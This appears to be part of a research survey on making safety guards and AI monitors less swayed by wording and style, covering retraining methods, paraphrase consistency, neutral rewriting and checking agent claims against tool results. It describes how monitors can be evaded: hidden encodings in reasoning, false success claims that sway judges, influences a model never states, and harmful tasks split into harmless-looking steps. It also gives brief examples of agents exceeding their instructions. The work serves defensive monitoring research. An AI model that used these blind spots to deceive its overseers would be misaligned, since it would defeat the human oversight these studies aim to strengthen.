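In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tried to make toxicity classifiers less dependent on swear words and dialect. They used 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two collections that Sap and colleagues had examined, and started with two methods that do not change the labels.

Debiased training uses two classifiers. One receives only the suspect feature, such as the number of swear words or the tweet's estimated dialect. The other receives the whole tweet, and training pushes it to learn what the suspect feature can't explain. The researchers then discard the first classifier. Data filtering instead removes easy examples from the training data, on the theory that a classifier usually gets these right by using a shortcut. The most successful filter kept only the hardest third of the tweets.

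Both methods had limited success. Debiased training aimed at swear words cut the false positive rate on harmless tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%. But the F1 score on all tweets fell from 0.92 to 0.86, because swearing does help predict the labels. When the training targeted dialect, the false positive rate on African American English tweets fell only from 16.8% to 16.1%. Filtering lowered it to 13.7% with no loss of F1 but left the racial gap almost unchanged. On a separate set of tweets whose authors had stated their race, the original classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. After filtering, it flagged 11.7% and 6.4%.

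The researchers then changed the labels. They had GPT-3, an early large language model, reword African American English tweets in white-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated the reworded version harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. A classifier trained on the new labels had a false positive rate of 12.7% on African American English. It flagged 10.6% of tweets by African American authors and 6.9% of those by white authors, the smallest gap of any method. F1 fell by 0.7 points out of 100, but this may not be a real loss, since the test labels have the same bias.

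Relabelling probably did better because the other methods relied on the annotators' toxicity labels, which dialect still helped to predict. It beat the best filter by only one percentage point on false positives, though its advantage on the racial gap was clearer. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the new labels and agreed with 84% of them on average. The researchers warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably included few varieties of African American English.

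### Retraining a guard on three levels of explicitness

Karne changed the wording of the training examples but kept their labels. Karne first split the 647 harmful requests, each written at three levels of explicitness, into a training set of 450 and a test set of 197. Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard three times on each of several versions of the training data, each time resetting the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts. The main measure was recall on the 105 test requests that Gemma answered in their indirect wording.

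| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | Average recall on 24 outside test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts at all three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
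| The same, plus harmless prompts with alarming words and a penalty for drift | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The original wordings helped only modestly, probably because they contained little indirect language. Of the 647 originals, Karne's rewriting model classified 335 as blunt, 298 as direct and 14 as indirect.

Training on all three levels raised recall to 98%. But the harmless examples were ordinary chatbot prompts, so the rewriter's indirect style appeared only in requests labeled "unsafe". The guard then flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts written in that style. When Karne rewrote the harmless prompts at the same three levels, that rate fell to 1.1%, and recall was 89%.

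Lowering the threshold could not have achieved this, because the unmodified guard caught only 68% of the same requests even at a 10% false positive rate.

The 89% may overstate the guard's ability, though. The same procedure produced the training and test rewrites, so the guard could have learned one language model's style of indirect wording. The 24 outside test sets are a fairer check, because other researchers wrote them and Karne removed anything that closely matched the training text. Recall on these rose from 44% to 55%. The gain was largest for requests with a persuasive framing, where recall rose from 8% to 36%.

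### Why hard negatives taught a new shortcut

Developers often correct an over-sensitive classifier with hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench to the training data.

They did more harm than good. In the guard trained on both sets of rewrites, they lowered false positives on XSTest by about one point, but average recall on the outside test sets fell back to its starting level of 44%, and recall on persuasive requests dropped from 36% to 4%. The effect was worse for the guard trained on harmful requests in their original wording, which then caught only 4% of the answered indirect requests, compared with 24% for the untouched guard.

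Karne attributes this to the OR-Bench prompts, which are mostly roundabout requests on sensitive subjects, all labeled "safe." Persuasive harmful requests use much the same style, so the guard learned to treat that style as safe. It had learned the opposite shortcut from the harmful rewrites alone.

In each case, a style had appeared under only one label. This suggests putting every style under both labels, so that style no longer helps to predict the answer. Doing so reduced the weight on bluntness to zero in the linear probe example, and the success of probes trained on varied styles fits this approach. *SafeSwitch* (2025) applies it to probe training by having GPT-4 write a safe version of each unsafe prompt with the same sentence structure.

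### The remaining cost of alarming words

The principle also applies to vocabulary. After every kind of retraining in the table, the guard flagged more harmless XSTest prompts, such as questions about killing a computer process. The guard trained on original wordings had the highest rate, 13.7%, so the rewrites were not the cause. Ordinary chatbot prompts rarely contain words like "kill", so the guard had seen such words almost entirely in harmful requests.

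Karne therefore added 450 harmless requests that did contain such words, again at three levels of explicitness. This lowered the XSTest rate from 9.4% to 6.8%. Karne then added a penalty for changing the guard's verdicts on harmless text, so that the loss for each harmless example became

−log *p*(safe) + *D*(new guard, untouched guard),

where *p*(safe) is the probability the new guard gives to the correct label, and *D* measures how far its probabilities have moved from the untouched guard's. The rate fell to 4.8%, still far above the original 0.4%, and recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%.

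The harmless examples also need to include ordinary text. When Karne used the prompts with alarming words as the only harmless examples, the guard gave near-maximum scores to between 7% and 11% of ordinary chatbot prompts. Raising the threshold to compensate reduced recall on answered indirect requests to 40%.

Llama Guard 3 showed the same pattern but flagged more of the XSTest prompts. After training on both sets of rewrites, it flagged 30% of them, and the extra prompts and penalty only reduced this to 13%. All of Karne's requests were single messages in English. Retraining an agent monitor this way would require harmful and harmless transcripts in every style the agents use, and long transcripts are much harder to rewrite without changing what happened.

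### Same words, different intent

Karne's rewrites vary the wording of the same request. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, describes training data that instead varies the purpose and keeps the vocabulary similar. For each narrow type of harmful request, the company generated harmless requests on the same topic. For example, "accelerant" can appear both in a request about committing arson and in a question about investigating a fire. Pairs like these make sensitive words a poor predictor of the label. The company also applied the same framings, such as role-play, to both harmful and harmless requests.

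HaloGuard reads only the user's prompt. In Astroware's own tests on seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model averaged an F1 of 0.909 and the larger one 0.921, compared with 0.870 for the best other guard. The smaller model flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones.

Those scores reflect the whole method, including about 1.2 million training examples in 46 languages, so they don't show how much the pairs contributed. Astroware also based the style of its examples partly on the training portions of some of the same benchmarks, which may have given HaloGuard an advantage.

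Astroware's experience with languages is more informative about style. The company first translated only the harmful training examples, and the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Astroware then translated harmless examples too, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. The smaller released model still flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 16.2% in a group of mostly European languages.

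Astroware attributes this partly to a shortage of harmful examples, which made up 29% of its Indic training data and 30% of its Southeast Asian data. But the share was even lower, at 25%, for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard flagged only 22.5% of safe prompts. Something else must be involved, perhaps the quality of the translations or the underlying model's ability in each language. Training on both safe and harmful examples of a style removes one reason for a guard to rely on that style, but the guard still has to interpret the text correctly.

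### Training for the same verdict on every paraphrase

A guard can also learn to be consistent without any labels. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, took chatbot replies, had a language model paraphrase each one, and trained guards to give every version a similar score. If *p*ᵢ is the guard's estimate that version *i* is safe, and *p̂* is a common target for the whole set, the training minimises

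(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*|.

The choice of target mattered a good deal. Using the average of the scores pushed the guards towards labelling everything safe, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by about 1%.

Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose the target based on how the scores were distributed. If a few paraphrases scored as much safer than the rest, they used the 25th percentile, which stays close to the main group. If a few scored as much less safe, they used the 75th. For roughly symmetrical scores, they used a point slightly below the middle.

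They tested this on six guards and measured how often at least one paraphrase of a reply changed the verdict, averaged over three bands of confidence. For Llama Guard 3, the figure fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. The relative drop ranged from 45% to 81% across the six guards. Accuracy on the separate benchmark rose by one to three percentage points for five guards and fell by 0.1 points for the sixth.

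The averages may exaggerate the improvement, because training also moves replies from one confidence band to another. A related result shows how large this effect can be. The researchers rescaled the guards' confidence without moving the boundary between safe and unsafe, so no verdict could change, but the flip rate in the middle band of one family of guards fell from 50% to 3%.

Results on unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, were mixed. Verdicts became steadier on all six guards for replies that the guard had confidently judged unsafe, but less steady on three guards for replies it had confidently judged safe. In Llama Guard 3, for example, the rate for these safe replies rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

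The paraphrases are a weakness too. A small language model wrote them and checked that the meaning was the same. One of the published examples treats "Don't let anyone in" as equivalent to "Prevent any unauthorized access", although the second would let authorised people in. A guard trained on enough pairs like that could learn to ignore real differences in meaning.

A consistent verdict can still be wrong. After training, the two ShieldGemma guards flipped their verdicts much less often but were still correct on only 49% of the benchmark. Unlike consistency training alone, Karne's method can correct a guard that misjudges every wording of a request, because it gives the guard the correct label for each version.

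### Rewriting the text before judging it

Someone who can't retrain a monitor could have a language model rewrite each transcript in flat, uniform prose and show the monitor only the rewritten version. If the rewrites made every agent sound the same, tone couldn't affect the monitor's verdict.

Researchers have mostly studied paraphrasing a model's reasoning for a different purpose. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023) examined it as a defence against hidden encodings, in which a model's choice of words secretly carries information, and measured how much of a hidden message survives paraphrasing. A paraphrase might destroy such a code but keep the confident or apologetic tone, so success against encodings isn't evidence that paraphrasing makes a monitor less dependent on style.

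*RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested neutral rewriting as a remedy for style effects in the marking of mathematics. The researchers suspected that LLM judges marked real students' answers inaccurately because the answers were less polished than model-written text. They took 72 answers that a judge had mismarked by at least two points and had them rewritten in a standard format with the same logic. After the rewriting, the marks for 88.9% of them were still at least two points out. Style was evidently not the main problem there, so the result doesn't rule out that rewriting would help a monitor whose errors do come from style.

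The greater risk for monitoring is that rewriting deletes evidence. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) rewrites peer reviews to hide whether a person or an AI wrote them, so its rules remove first-person phrases, hedges, recommendations and evaluative language. But suppose an agent writes, "I probably shouldn't touch the production database, but nobody will check." Under similar rules, this might become "The production database is accessible," which omits the hedge showing that the agent knew it was exceeding its instructions.

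Style can also carry useful information openly. In one experiment in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), other capable models could tell from the style of a model's summaries what a loan decision should be. Neutral rewriting might erase a signal like that. The rewriting model may also be swayed by tone and, for instance, summarise a calm account of a deletion as routine maintenance.

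A more selective approach is to extract the user's goal. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a guard learns to write a short, objective summary of that goal before it gives a verdict. The instructions for checking these summaries call for rejecting any that omit a detail that changes the harm, such as the fact that the target is a child. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) leaves the text unchanged. A trained module identifies features that are only style, such as wordiness, and tells the judge not to reward them. The judge loses no evidence this way, but the method depends on the judge following the instruction, and warnings and rubrics have had only partial success with other judges.

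Formatting is the easiest kind of style to remove, because a simple program can strip it without changing a word. *Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests that this would be worthwhile, since four of the five LLM judges it tested strongly preferred formatted answers to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

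### Checking claims against actions

A monitor can avoid depending on the agent's account by checking it against the tool results. This matters because neutral prose would not correct a false claim, and false claims swayed some judges in *Gaming the Judge* far more than tone did. If the agent reports that all the tests passed, the monitor looks for the test run and reads its output. It then reaches the same verdict whether the report is cheerful or nervous, because the tone doesn't change the test output.

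The warning that partly helped those judges was a simple version of this remedy. A stricter design could require the monitor to list each factual claim and cite the tool result that supports it, which would make unsupported claims easier to spot.

This check can't catch a harmful plan in which every claim is true. *AgentHazard* (2026) tests a related problem, using tasks split into steps that each look harmless. None of the guards it tested flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first step alone, and the best guard flagged 27% when given all the steps. Those guards saw only the instructions, not what the agent did, so a monitor with the full record might do better. But it would have to consider what the steps do together, as well as whether each report is accurate.

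Tool results also can't establish a motive, such as why an agent left a backup open to the internet, and the agent's written reasoning may not either. Schulz (2025) notes in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that a model can write its justification after the fact and that considerations it never mentions can determine its answer. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), such rationalised reasoning could mislead a monitor even when the model isn't trying to.

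Comparing a model's claims with tool results would not reveal an influence that the model never mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared influences stated as instructions with the same influences delivered implicitly. The implicit ones still changed the models' behaviour, but monitors' detection rates for them were 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of four settings and 11 points lower in a third.

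The tool results also have to be genuine, so the monitor needs a copy that the agent can't edit.

The agent's reasoning is still worth monitoring. Korbak and colleagues point out that misbehaving models often state their plans openly, with remarks such as "Let's hack", and that a monitor that reads them may catch more than one that sees only actions. As a compromise, the monitor could let the reasoning raise a transcript's suspicion score but never lower it. An agent would then gain nothing by sounding reassuring. However, alarming words could still cause false alarms, and a good explanation could no longer clear an odd-looking action.

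### How the remedies compare

The gains below come from different tests, so they can't be ranked. In every row, the people who proposed or studied the remedy also measured the gain.

| Remedy | Kind of monitor | Measured gain | Cost or limit | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling tweets in African American English | Toxicity classifier | False positives on that dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7% | F1 fell by 0.7 points; some new labels were wrong | Zhou and colleagues (2021) |
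| Harmful and harmless prompts at three levels of explicitness | Text guard | Recall on answered indirect requests rose from 24% to 89% | XSTest false positives rose from 0.4% to 9.4% | Karne |
| The same, plus harmless prompts with alarming words and a penalty for drift | Text guard | Recall rose from 24% to 88% | XSTest false positives rose to 4.8%; smaller gain on persuasive requests | Karne |
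| Pairs with the same topic and vocabulary but different intent | Text guard | Average F1 of 0.909, against 0.870 for the best other guard | Reflects the whole recipe; many false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages | *HaloGuard 1.0* |
| Training for consistent verdicts across paraphrases | Text guards that judge replies | Flips fell by 45% to 81% in relative terms | Flips on confidently safe text in new styles rose for three of six guards | Pinneri and Louizos |
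| More varied styles in the training data | Activation probe | Average AUROC on unfamiliar styles rose from 0.76 or 0.49, depending on the model, to about 0.98 | Did not fix poor transfer between kinds of deception | *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* |
| Neutral rewriting | LLM judge of mathematics | 11% of 72 badly marked answers were no longer two or more points out | May delete hedges and signs of intent | *RealMath-Eval* |
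| Warning the judge to rely on actions | LLM judge of web agents | For GPT-4o, the rise in false positives after false claims fell from 27 to 18 points | Strong warnings also made judges reject more real successes | *Gaming the Judge* |
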